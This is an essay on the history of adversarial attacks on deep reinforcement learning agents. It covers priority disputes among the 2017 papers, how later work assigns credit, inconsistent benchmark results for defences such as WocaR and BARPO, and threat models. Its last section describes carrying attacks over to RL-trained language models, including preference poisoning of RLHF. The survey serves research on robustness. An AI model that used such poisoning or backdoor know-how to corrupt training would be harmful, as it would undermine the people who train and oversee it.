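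A bibliography gives a rough idea of which years' work researchers still use. The December 2025 paper in which Li and colleagues introduced the BARPO defence cites at least 37 works on attacking reinforcement learning agents or making them robust, leaving aside the older theory of robust Markov decision processes:

| Year of publication | Works cited (at least) |
|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 |
| 2018–2019 | 4 |
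| 2020–2021 | 10 |
| 2022–2023 | 8 |
| 2024–2025 | 10 |

One group chose these works for its own purposes, so the numbers do not measure how many papers appeared. They still fit the description of a slow start, since 2018 and 2019 together contribute fewer works than 2017 alone. They also show a change in where such research appears. Huang and colleagues presented at a workshop, as did Kos and Song, while all eight cited works from 2024 appeared at leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICLR, ICML or AAAI).

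It is easier to date the main branches of the subject:

| Date | Work | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| January 2017 | Behzadan and Munir | Adversarial examples against an agent that is still learning |
| February 2017 | Huang and colleagues | Adversarial examples that make a finished agent lose games |
| March 2017 | Lin and colleagues | Planned attacks that lead an agent to a chosen state |
| May 2017 | Kos and Song | Value estimates as a guide to when to attack |
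| 2019 | Kiourti and colleagues | Backdoors in Atari agents |
| 2019 | Gleave and colleagues | Opponents that win through their actions alone |
| 2020 | Zhang and colleagues | A mathematical model of false observations, and a defence based on it |
| 2022 | Wang and colleagues | An opponent that beats a superhuman Go program |
| 2024 | Shi and colleagues | A learned attack that unbalances a real four-legged robot |

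Researchers have also applied the methods to particular industries. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* cites work on poisoning attacks against systems that set energy prices and on detecting attacks against drones.

### What each group claimed to be first at

Behzadan and Munir wrote in January 2017 that they "establish" the vulnerability of deep Q-networks, and they described their class of attacks as novel. They called the work preliminary and did not claim to be first.

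Huang and colleagues claimed only to be the first to study adversarial examples that interfere with an agent at test time. They cited the January report as a study of interference with training, and described its attacker as trying to keep the agent from learning anything meaningful. Behzadan and Munir had claimed more in that report, that the attacker could induce a policy of its choice, but Huang and colleagues' description is closer to what the experiment showed.

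The words "test time" don't fully separate the two papers, because Behzadan and Munir had first tried adversarial examples on saved copies of the victim's network, whose weights were fixed, as they are in a finished agent. But they did not let a finished agent play under attack and measure how much worse it did, so Huang and colleagues have a good claim to the first demonstration of lost return at test time. Of the four papers, the January report was the first to show that adversarial examples fool a deep Q-network and transfer to another.

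Lin and colleagues claimed to have made the first planning-based attack on a deep RL agent. They described the paper by Huang and colleagues as contemporary with their own, and wrote that adversarial examples for such agents remained largely unexplored. They also knew of no earlier work on defending agents. Yet Behzadan and Munir had discussed defences in January, suggesting that an agent could make more random moves when its performance drops, or filter out regular patterns of interference.

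Kos and Song claimed to be "among the first" to study adversarial examples against deep RL policies. They also claimed to be the first to compare such examples with random noise, to use the value function to time an attack, and to test whether retraining makes an agent more resistant. Their paper was the last of the four to be released, in May, but Ilahi and colleagues date its workshop to April, so the work must be older than its release date suggests. Kos and Song described their study and Huang and colleagues' as concurrent and independent.

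The two later papers, by Lin and colleagues and by Kos and Song, both cite Huang and colleagues' February paper but not Behzadan and Munir's January report, so a reader who started with either one would not have found the January report in its references. Of the four papers, only Huang and colleagues' cites the January report, and none cites either of the two later papers.

### How later papers tell the story

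*Security Matters* says in its short passage on reinforcement learning that Huang and colleagues were the first to study adversarial attacks in that setting and that Lin and colleagues extended their research. The passage does not mention the January report.

In their December 2025 paper, Li and colleagues cite all four early papers in the introduction. But in their review of attacks on observations, they write that the weakness was "initially exposed by Huang et al." and that Lin and colleagues and Kos and Song built on this discovery. They leave out Behzadan and Munir's January report, even though they cite it in the introduction and Behzadan and Munir also attacked by altering observations.

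Both accounts describe parallel work as a sequence. Lin and colleagues, like Kos and Song, had presented their study as contemporary with the February paper, not as an extension of it. In their 2018 review, Behzadan and Munir trace the start of the research to both their own report and the one by Huang and colleagues. They stood to benefit from this version, but it is the most accurate of the three.

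Credit for first reporting adversarial examples has also gone to a slightly later paper. Wu and colleagues credit Goodfellow and colleagues with first observing that neural networks are highly sensitive to small changes in their input, but Szegedy and colleagues, Goodfellow among them, had reported this a year earlier. The later paper introduced FGSM, and in both histories the credited paper had a method that others could easily reuse.

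Citation counts would not settle which paper gets the credit. Li and colleagues cite all four early papers but credit only one with the discovery. Counts also vary by database and date, so a fair ranking would need all four from the same source on the same day.

### Why one paper may have received more credit

The attack by Huang and colleagues is easy to run because it needs only a trained agent and one gradient computation per observation. Anyone with a new attack or defence can include it as a comparison, and will then cite its source. Sun and colleagues did this when they tested DQN and A2C agents. The attack in the January report takes more preparation and has to run throughout the victim's training.

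The February paper was also broader, covering three algorithms and four standard Atari games, while Behzadan and Munir tested one algorithm on their own version of Pong. That breadth gives writers a good reason to choose it when they need a single source for the claim that deep RL agents are vulnerable. Its title, "Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies", also helps because it describes the whole subject, whereas "policy induction attacks" refers to one technique.

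Reputation and publicity probably affected which papers got the credit. Goodfellow and Papernot were already well known for their work on adversarial examples, and OpenAI presented the results to a general technical audience within weeks. Behzadan and Munir, at the University of Nevada, Reno, had no such record in the subject.

The paper by Kos and Song partly tests these explanations. Song was at Berkeley, like three of the five people behind the February paper, and both papers went to the same workshop. Later writers still treat it as a follow-up, so a Berkeley affiliation and a place at that workshop were not enough to earn credit for starting the field. But Kos and Song released their paper three months after the February one and tested only one game, so the comparison can't show how much OpenAI's name mattered.

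Papers on training-time attacks would better test why Huang and colleagues get the credit. If the main reason is that most researchers attack finished agents, then those who attack agents during training should name Behzadan and Munir more often. If the main reason is reputation, Huang and colleagues' February paper should lead in both groups.

### What later researchers inherited

All four early papers used some version of Pong, and three of Lin and colleagues' five games were among the four that Huang and colleagues had used. For simulated robots, researchers settled on a few tasks in the MuJoCo simulator. Li and colleagues chose the hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah and Ant because earlier papers on defences had used them. They allowed changes of up to 0.15 in Ant, the same limit as the 2022 paper that introduced the WocaR defence.

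Shared tests should make results comparable between papers, but they don't always do so. Both the 2022 paper and Li and colleagues tested the same three defences in Ant against the PA-AD attack. The average returns under attack were:

| Defence | 2022 comparison | December 2025 comparison |
|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | −1,296 | 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 1,544 | 3,261 |
| WocaR | 3,164 | 1,830 |

WocaR ranked first of the three defences in its own developers' comparison and last in the later one by Li and colleagues, who ran the official code for each defence, trained 17 agents per method and reported the median. They also tuned the strength of each method's penalty, so their agents may have differed from the earlier ones in important ways. A poorly trained attacker can also make a defence look stronger than it is.

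Both groups were introducing a new defence, which gave them more reason to tune their own method than their rivals'. In the later comparison, BARPO had the highest worst-case return on all four robots, and its lead over the next best defence ranged from 4 percent in the hopper to 154 percent in Walker2d. An independent group would need to attack the same trained agents to find out which ranking is right. *Robust Gymnasium*, a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning cited in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, is an attempt to standardise more of the testing.

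Limiting each change to a small ε came from image classification. Huang and colleagues explained that such limits are meant to make a change less noticeable to a human observer, which makes some sense for an Atari screen. A MuJoCo agent, however, receives numbers such as joint angles and speeds, which nobody normally watches, so a limit of 0.15 has no obvious connection with what a person would notice. The limit could represent sensor error, but then somebody has to measure real sensors, as Shi and colleagues did for their walking robot. Even for images, *Security Matters* warned in 2018 that the distance between two inputs may not match the difference people perceive.

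FGSM also stayed in use beyond the first work on attacking policies. Huang and colleagues chose it because researchers commonly use methods that need little computation for exploratory work, even if they succeed somewhat less often. Lin and colleagues soon described attacking every observation this way as preliminary, but later papers kept FGSM as a standard comparison. A new attack that beats FGSM, or a defence that withstands it, has only weak evidence in its favour.

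Later papers followed Huang and colleagues in using average return as their main measure. Behzadan and Munir had used the share of changed actions in their first tests, but that measure is harder to relate to damage. Average return alone, though, does not distinguish a robot that always walks slowly from one that usually walks well and sometimes falls.

### An attempt to widen the subject

In their 2018 review, Behzadan and Munir argued that research had concentrated on narrow aspects of security. They wanted a general threat model covering everything an attacker can reach, what the attacker can do and what it wants, during and after training.

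Researchers began by separating security from safety. Research on safe reinforcement learning tries to ensure that an agent does not learn to break certain rules, such as a rule that a vehicle must avoid collisions. Security concerns somebody who deliberately makes the system fail. A system can be safe in this sense without being secure. For example, a vehicle's policy may provably avoid collisions when its observations are correct, but an attacker may still cause a crash by falsifying them. The crash would not invalidate the proof, which covers only correct observations.

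The review also brought in attacks on confidentiality from machine learning security. An attacker may be able to reconstruct a model by submitting inputs and recording outputs, which steals somebody's work and makes later attacks easier. Other attacks try to recover the training data or find out whether it included a particular record. Attacks like these may succeed without lowering the victim's return.

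Behzadan and Munir pointed out that reinforcement learning also changes the problem of detecting poisoned data. An ordinary classifier usually learns from examples drawn from a fixed distribution, and poisoning shifts that distribution. A reinforcement learning agent's data shift even without an attacker, because the agent visits new situations as its policy improves. A defender who looks only for unusual data could therefore raise false alarms as the agent improves, or miss an attack that resembles normal learning.

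The review listed open problems as a roadmap, but the list's influence is hard to judge. Researchers later studied backdoors, stolen policies and hostile opponents, but they might have done so without it. They also kept working on the original problem of altered observations, which all six attacks in the December 2025 tests by Li and colleagues used.

### Reinforcement learning for language models

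By 2025 researchers were using reinforcement learning to train large models, an important application that none of the four early papers discussed. Li and colleagues list it among the real-world uses of reinforcement learning, next to robotics and autonomous driving, and cite three works from that year. The first used reinforcement learning to improve the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a language model. The second trained language models to correct their own mistakes, and the third used feedback from a proof-checking program to train a model that writes mathematical proofs.

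A language model trained with reinforcement learning is also a neural policy. Its observation is the text so far, its action is the next word or part of a word, and its reward may come from people's preferences or from a check of the final answer. But the early attacks can't be applied to it directly. An attacker can't change a word by 0.001, and a user normally writes the whole request, so there is often no original input to stay close to. The attacker may also want one particular forbidden answer, and then lost return is a poor measure of whether the attack worked.

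Attacks on training carry over more easily to systems whose reward is based on people's preferences, because false preferences can mislead them just as false rewards mislead a game-playing agent. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* studied such an attack in 2026.

Researchers continued to study the older kind of agent after this new use appeared. Li and colleagues mention large models only as an application and run their experiments on simulated robots. They also cite ten or more works from 2024 and 2025 on attacks and robustness, all of which concern the older kind of agent.
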